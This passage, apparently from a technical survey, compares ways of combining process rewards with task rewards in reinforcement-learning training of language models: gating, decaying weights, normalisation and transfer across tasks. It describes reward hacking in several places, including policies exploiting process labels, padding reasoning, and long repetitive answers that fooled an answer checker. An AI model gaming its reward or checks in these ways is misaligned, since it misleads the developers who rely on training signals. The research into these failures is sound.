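Forbes and colleagues analysed existing attempts and did not train a policy, so the table does not show how often a model would learn to exploit the labels. The zeros for mean subtraction follow from the algebra. The 48.0% overstates the danger, since a correct attempt counts as an error whenever another correct attempt has more good steps. The clearest incentive to be wrong is in the 3.2% of attempts that reached the top with a wrong answer. Delta has more of these, but a wrong attempt can reach the top under Delta only if no correct attempt at the same question has a good first step. Many of those cases may come from questions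 that no attempt answered correctly.

Mean subtraction also limits the choice of training method, because the corrected process scores can affect training only if the method credits steps separately. Ordinary GRPO uses one total per rollout, and the corrected scores add nothing to it. The result is the same as training on the task reward alone, but running the PRM takes extra compute.

In that case, the guarantee for whole attempts does not automatically hold for each step. Suppose the first step has a label of −1. One continuation earns −1 and −1 and reaches the right answer, and another earns +1 and +1 and reaches a wrong one. After subtracting each attempt's mean, the corrected scores are 0, 0, 0 and −4/3, +2/3, +2/3. A method that credits step 2 with the rewards from then on gives it 1 in the correct attempt and 4/3 in the wrong one, because the offsetting penalty falls on step 1 and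 is left out of step 2's credit. A process weight λ below 0.75 would restore the right order here, so λ still has to be chosen carefully. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because the shaping rewards still to come from any state always add up to −Φ of that state, whichever continuation follows.

### When nearly every attempt fails

A strict gate removes the process reward when every rollout in a group fails, which is often when developers most want it. Under GRPO, the gated reward can distinguish better reasoning from worse only when at least two rollouts in the group succeed. If only one has a non-zero reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same advantage however large that reward is, so the process bonus has no effect.

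| Success rate per rollout | Groups of eight with no success | Groups of eight with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 96% |

(The table assumes that every rollout has the same chance of success. Real problems vary in difficulty, which usually produces more groups with no success at all.)

At a 2% success rate, a gate therefore leaves the policy with little more than the task reward. Multiplying the two rewards has the same problem, as does PAPO. PROF's filter cannot help either, because it leaves the task reward unchanged.

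One solution is to introduce the gate later. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends first teaching the model from examples, then giving partial credit while the reward is stuck at zero, and gating the reward on correctness once the policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts. For a search agent, Verma uses a smooth gate based on the Swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), instead of an abrupt switch.

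A softer gate lets some process reward through early in training, but it did worse than a strict gate in Fan and colleagues' comparison, which used a model that could already solve many coding problems. The result may not hold for a weaker model, which would give the strict gate few successes to reward. A developer who tries a soft gate should subtract only the group mean, so that a small process reward stays small when every attempt fails.

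### Gating compared with decay

A gate and a decaying weight both reduce the harm from a flawed process reward. The gate removes that reward from failed attempts throughout training, while the decaying weight removes it from all attempts after a certain point.

| | Gate | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A reliable check of every attempt, and groups with several successes | A process reward that helps early, and a decay that ends before the damage starts |
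| When it fails | The policy rarely succeeds, or the check accepts bad attempts | The policy learns the exploit before the weight falls, or still cannot learn from the task reward afterwards |
| Good reasoning in failed attempts | Earns nothing | Earns reward early in training |
| Pressure late in training | Continues among correct attempts | Stops at a weight of zero |

A gate needs no schedule, because the process reward takes effect on each problem as the policy starts to solve it. A gate would probably have helped in the video-editing study, because attempts that kept checking and never delivered an edit would have received no process reward.

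A gate is only as reliable as the answer checker it uses. Cheng and colleagues found long, repetitive answers that their checker accepted as correct, and a burst of these could make training collapse within five updates. A gate would have given these answers the process reward as well. A gate also leaves the policy free to pad or polish the reasoning in correct answers until the end of the run. Decaying the process reward's weight to zero would stop this.

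The two can work together if successes and failures have separate process weights:

R = T + λ_s · P for a successful attempt, and R = T + λ_f · P for a failed one

Setting λ_f to zero gives a strict gate, and setting the two weights equal gives the plain sum. A developer facing a hard task could start with a small λ_f and lower it to zero as groups with two or more successes become common, while keeping λ_s constant. The developer should again subtract only the group mean from the reward. None of these studies tested this combination. A fair trial would compare it with a gate that is strict from the start, on a task where the untrained policy succeeds only a few per cent of the time.

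## How far the findings carry over to other tasks, models and judges

Even if a process reward helps in one experiment, the trained policy may not do better on problems unlike those it trained on, and the recipe (the weight, the normalisation and any schedule) may not work with another task, model or judge. Several studies report gains on unfamiliar problems, but the evidence that recipes transfer is weaker. When Ye and colleagues used a process weight from another study, their policy did worse than with the task reward alone.

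### Harder problems than the training set

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch to control what it had seen. It learned from 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, each with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested the model on problems with 15 to 20, which it could almost never solve before GRPO.

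A program builds each problem from a graph of quantities, so it knows every correct intermediate step. The process score is the share of those steps for which the model defines the right quantity, derives it from the right earlier quantities and gets the right value. Extra steps do not change the score, so padding gains nothing. The reward was

R = α · R_task + (1 − α) · R_process

Here α is the task reward's share of the total reward. Among the mixtures, α = 0.2 gave the best balance between correct answers and consistent reasoning. This is equivalent to a process weight λ of 4, far past the point where a wrong attempt can outscore a correct one. With 12 reference steps, an attempt that goes wrong only at the last step earns 0.73, while a correct answer with half the steps right earns 0.60. Ranking the wrong attempt higher is reasonable here because the program checks each step exactly.

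A stricter version, which gave the task reward only if every step was correct, did even better. Overall, checking the steps raised the single-attempt success rate on the harder problems by 4% to 5%. However, the test counted an attempt as successful only if all its steps and its answer were right, which is the same check the process reward used. Some of the gain may therefore come from fuller reasoning behind answers the model would have got right anyway.

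The strict reward gives nothing for partly correct reasoning, so it works only if the policy sometimes writes a perfect solution. Zhang and colleagues met this condition by training on problems that were difficult for the model but that it could sometimes solve. In a related experiment, training on problems with 17 to 20 operations barely improved the model. In another, reinforcement learning worked in a new story setting, such as schools instead of zoos, if about 1% of the pre-training data came from that setting, but not if the share was 0.1% or less. The study compared the reward mixtures only on deeper problems, so the benefit of checking steps might not extend to new settings.

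### Transfer across subjects

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, tested models on a wider range of subjects. (This is a different Wang from the author of the ALFWorld study.) Their process score has three parts, none of which uses the correct answer:

- confidence, which is how probable the model finds its own reasoning and answer
- relevance, which is how closely the reasoning relates to the question, any supplied documents and the answer
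- coherence, which is a rating of the text by a reward model with 70 billion parameters

They normalised each part and weighted them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Sahoo's continuous reward on GSM8K also included confidence and consistency, but did badly. The large coherence model probably explains much of the difference. When Wang and colleagues used the score to choose among several attempts at the same question, coherence alone came within 0.2 percentage points of the full score for all three models they tested, while confidence alone did worse than choosing at random.

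One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B directly on pairs of better and worse attempts at questions from RewardBench 2, a collection of preference data. One version paired the attempts with the highest and lowest process scores, whether or not their answers were correct. The other paired a random correct attempt with a random wrong one. Choosing by process score gave better results on all 19 benchmarks, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of task used in training. The gains were 1.8 and 4.5 points on the two preference benchmarks, which most resemble the training data, and 5.0 points on Math500, a set of mathematics problems.

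Part of this gain may come from how they chose the pairs, because the highest and lowest of 20 scores give a sharper contrast than two random picks. A third version used a different reward model, with 8 billion parameters, to choose the pairs. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with these pairs on every benchmark, but a second model, R1-Distil-Llama8B, did better on four of the 19 benchmarks, including Math500.

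The GRPO experiment is closer to the usual problem of combining two rewards. Wang and colleagues normalised the task and process rewards separately and added the advantages with λ = 1. Across three 8-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks, the combination beat the task reward alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. It beat the process reward alone in only 14 and did worse than it in eight.

The task-only baseline was weak, at least for Qwen3-8B. Training on the task reward alone left its AIME score unchanged at 38.0% and lowered its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 48.0% to 43.9%. Training on the combined reward reached 45.3% on AIME and 56.6% on GPQA. A better-tuned task-only run might have closed some of that gap.

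### Medical questions and disagreement between judges

In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues applied the same training method to two subjects with free-text answers, reading comprehension (the DROP dataset) and medical exam questions. Each time, they trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so their results bear on whether the method transfers between subjects, not on whether a trained policy does.

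The policy first sees the question with its correct answer and writes several chains of reasoning. The method keeps the chain that makes the correct answer most probable and uses it as a reference. It then scores each step of an ordinary attempt by how much the reasoning so far raises the probability of the rest of the reference. The last step's score is the probability of the correct answer, and later steps get more weight.

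The weighting rule is the opposite of a gate. Training uses only the task reward if any attempt in a group succeeds, and only the process reward if they all fail. Badly formatted attempts get −1 in either case. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy on DROP was 70.7%, compared with 68.4% without the process reward and 69.9% when the two rewards were simply added. The 0.8-point improvement over simple addition could be noise, since the standard error on the 2,000-question test is about one point. A 3-billion-parameter model also improved, from 74.4% to 77.3%.

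After training with P2S, the average score on the medical questions rose from 22.4% to 24.3%, but the score rose under only two of the three judges. The share of answers marked correct rose from 19.2% to 24.3% with Claude as the judge and from 19.2% to 22.7% with GPT-4o. It fell from 27.0% to 25.9% with a small verifier that has 1.5 billion parameters.

Another method in the same comparison used this verifier's verdict as its reward. On medical questions, the resulting model scored 27.5% with the verifier as judge, the highest score of any method. It scored only 19.2% with Claude and 17.2% with GPT-4o, no better than the untrained model. On DROP, the same method raised accuracy by about 15 points or more according to all three judges. A judge that works well as a reward in one subject can therefore mislead in another, and a developer who evaluated the medical model only with the training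 judge would not have seen the problem.

### The experiments side by side

The table covers experiments that compared a combination of rewards, or a filter based on process scores, with the task reward alone. It leaves out most studies of adaptive weights, including *ChipSeek* and *JudgePanel*, because they used fixed weights as their baseline. The studies used different measures, so results are comparable only within a row or between rows from the same study.

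| Study | Task | Policy size | Source of the process score | Normalisation | Weighting rule | Task reward alone → with process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Household tasks, up to 50 steps | 4B | Program checking the agent's predictions | After adding | Fixed | 44.1% → 0% |
| Wang | Same | 4B | Same | Mean subtracted only | Fixed | 52.6% → 51.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Video editing, 15 to 87 turns | 9B | LLM judge for each turn | Separate | Fixed | 0.413 → 0.334 |
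| Zhao and colleagues | Same | 9B | Same | Separate | Decay to zero | 0.413 → 0.447 |
| Gao, Xu and colleagues | Mathematics, one answer | 1.5B | PRM, summed over steps | None within groups (PPO) | Fixed | 30.6% → 11.2% |
| Gao, Xu and colleagues | Same | 1.5B | Same PRM, with Clipping and Delta | None within groups (PPO) | Fixed | 30.6% → 31.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics, one answer | 7B | PRM | After adding | Fixed | 49.9% → 47.3% |
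| Ye and colleagues | Same | 7B | Same | Task reward only | Filter | 49.9% → 51.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | Mathematics, one answer | 7B | LLM judge with a rubric | Separate, among correct answers | Fixed | 46.3% → 51.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | Programming, one answer | 7B | Trained reward model | After adding | Gate | 54.9% → 58.5% |
| Palandye and colleagues | School mathematics, one answer | 0.5B | Match with a worked solution | After adding | Fixed share of 0.9 | 53.8% → 61.1% |
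| Zhang and colleagues | Generated arithmetic, one answer | 0.1B | Exact check of each step | After adding | Fixed share or strict check | Up 4% to 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions in several subjects | 8B | Reward models and token probabilities | Separate | Fixed | Better in 22 of 24 comparisons |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reading comprehension, one answer | 1.5B | Probability of reference reasoning | One reward per group | Process reward only if all fail | 68.4% → 70.7% |

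Four studies appear twice in the table because each tested two ways of using the process score in training, with the same task, policy and source of the score. In each study, one method made the policy worse, and the other removed the damage or improved on the task reward. These pairs are the most reliable evidence in the table because little else differs between the two rows. They also show that whether a process score helps or harms the policy depends on how training uses it.

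### Possible explanations for the mixed results

Whether a fixed weight fails may depend more on how much longer attempts can get than on how long they already are. Both agent tasks went badly under a fixed weight, but two policies also got worse on mathematics problems that take a single answer. In video editing, the fixed weight helped on Fine Cut, which has the longest attempts. The untrained agent was already close to the turn limit on Fine Cut and far below it on the other tasks.

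Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain on Fine Cut to its mix of good and bad turns. This explanation may hold for long tasks, but it does not explain the gains in programming or in PAPO's mathematics runs, where each attempt received a single process score. Fine Cut also differs from the other tasks in length and relies more heavily on a judge model. Shuffling the turn scores within each attempt could help separate these causes, because it would keep the total the same but remove the information about which turns were good. If results on Fine Cut still improved, the mix of turns would not be the reason.

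The judge's reliability matters, but its accuracy on existing attempts predicts the result of training poorly. In Wang's household tasks, a program checked predictions exactly and the policy still collapsed, while Fan and colleagues' much less accurate reward model helped when used behind a gate. It is more useful for the developer to know how high a process score an attempt can earn without making progress on the task, and how much of that score counts towards the policy's reward. The exact checks on arithmetic did well partly because the correct steps lead to the correct answer.

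All-fail groups help explain how strongly a process reward acts, but they are less useful for explaining whether it helps. In Wang's runs, a tiny prediction reward had full control over the policy in these groups. The process reward in *P2S* also has full control in all-fail groups, and accuracy improved. That reward depends on the correct answer, so a policy that optimises it should usually move towards success. *P2S* also began with supervised training, which probably made all-fail groups less common. Gao, Xu and colleagues used PPO, which does not use groups, so all-fail groups cannot explain the collapse they observed.

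The table can't show which of these causes matters most, because they vary together. Both agent tasks use models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and reward individual steps or turns. The exact checks of reasoning steps come from short arithmetic problems. Most policies in the table are Qwen models, and none has more than 9 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that model family or size can matter, since adding the PRM score harmed their Llama model far more than their two Qwen models.

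### The case for the task reward alone

One argument for a process reward is that GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same credit. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that this is only partly true. Suppose eight attempts share a first step and then split. Four take one approach and three of them succeed. The other four take a second approach and one succeeds. The opening step of the first approach appears in four attempts, so training adds three positive advantages and one negative one for the same tokens. The result is the same as giving that step a process reward of 0.75, its observed success rate, against a group average of 0.5.

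The proof assumes that the code averages the loss over all tokens, rather than within each attempt first, and makes one update per batch. It also requires attempts to begin with identical text. In a training run with groups of six, 99.8% of groups contained attempts that began with the same text, and the shared portion grew as the policy improved.

Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in this hidden credit. If the best attempt shares its opening with two failures, the opening's average reward can fall below the group mean, and training then discourages that opening. Their correction divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that are identical up to that point. With this correction, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 55.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a KL penalty, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. For a 1-billion-parameter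 Llama model, it rose from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty and fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with it.

This weakens the case for a separate process reward, but the hidden credit has several limits. It stops at the first token where an attempt differs from all the others, so later steps are credited only with that attempt's result. It is zero when every attempt fails. It also measures how often an opening leads to success, so a shortcut that reliably finds the right answer earns as much as sound reasoning. Sullivan and Koller did not compare their method with an explicit process reward, and they trained only small models on one dataset.

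Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that the task reward can be enough even on long tasks if the policy makes more attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both successes and failures, and so provides a learning signal, is

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. One study trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that an agent controls by writing code. Within about ten updates, every group of 32 attempts at a task included at least one success. The success rate on ordinary test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5% with a limit of 50 turns. With 100 turns, the trained model succeeded on 66.1% of a harder test set that includes unfamiliar applications, compared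 with 19.7% for the untrained model.

The approach also worked for repairing software. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on data that excluded every project in SWE-bench Verified, and its score on that benchmark rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward depended on more than success, because an attempt that produced no usable patch earned −0.2 instead of 0.

Further AppWorld runs changed one setting at a time. Reducing the group from 32 attempts to eight lowered the success rate by 16.4 points, but it also cut total practice to a quarter. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed lowered the success rate by 1.8 points, which could be noise because each setting was run only once. Partial credit is still a task reward, so this comparison is weak evidence about a judge or PRM that scores the work itself. Pu and colleagues did not compare eight attempts with a process reward to 32 attempts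 without one, using equal compute.

More attempts help only if the policy sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 2%, a group needs about 80 attempts to have an 80% chance of being mixed, and at 0.1% it needs about 1,600. A policy may also solve a task without working thoroughly. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long searches, argues that the answer reward gives the policy little incentive to keep exploring in successful attempts. It therefore adds a capped bonus for tool calls, only for attempts whose answer earns some reward.

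### An experiment on whether recipes transfer

A more decisive experiment would tune each method on one family of tasks and then use the same settings on others. A team could tune on mathematics, for example, and test on programming, multi-turn search and household tasks. On each new family, it would compare six versions of training:

- the task reward alone, with eight attempts per problem
- the task reward alone, with as many extra attempts as the cost of the judge would buy
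- a fixed process weight
- a decaying process weight
- a gate
- a fixed process weight tuned on the new family itself

The version with extra attempts would test Pu and colleagues' argument with compute held equal. Tuning the weight on the new family would show how much performance is lost by reusing a weight tuned elsewhere. All versions should normalise the rewards in the same way. The decay should begin when a measured condition is met, such as every attempt failing in fewer than a fifth of groups, rather than at a preset update.

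Researchers could measure the results with hidden tests or known answers, and ask people to grade a sample of the reasoning without telling them which method produced it. Neither measure should affect the reward or the choice of checkpoint. Repeating the runs with a judge from another model family would show whether the recipe depends on a particular judge.

Each version needs several seeds. If the results of runs that differed only in seed had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points. With five seeds per version, this would fall to about 1.3, so a difference of three points would be fairly convincing. Six versions, three new families and five seeds make 90 runs. If each took as long as Deng and colleagues' robot runs, the total would be 1,080 to 1,440 hours on eight H100 processors, not counting tuning or a second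 judge. A smaller team could start by comparing a borrowed fixed weight with the task reward alone on one new family, which would take ten runs.
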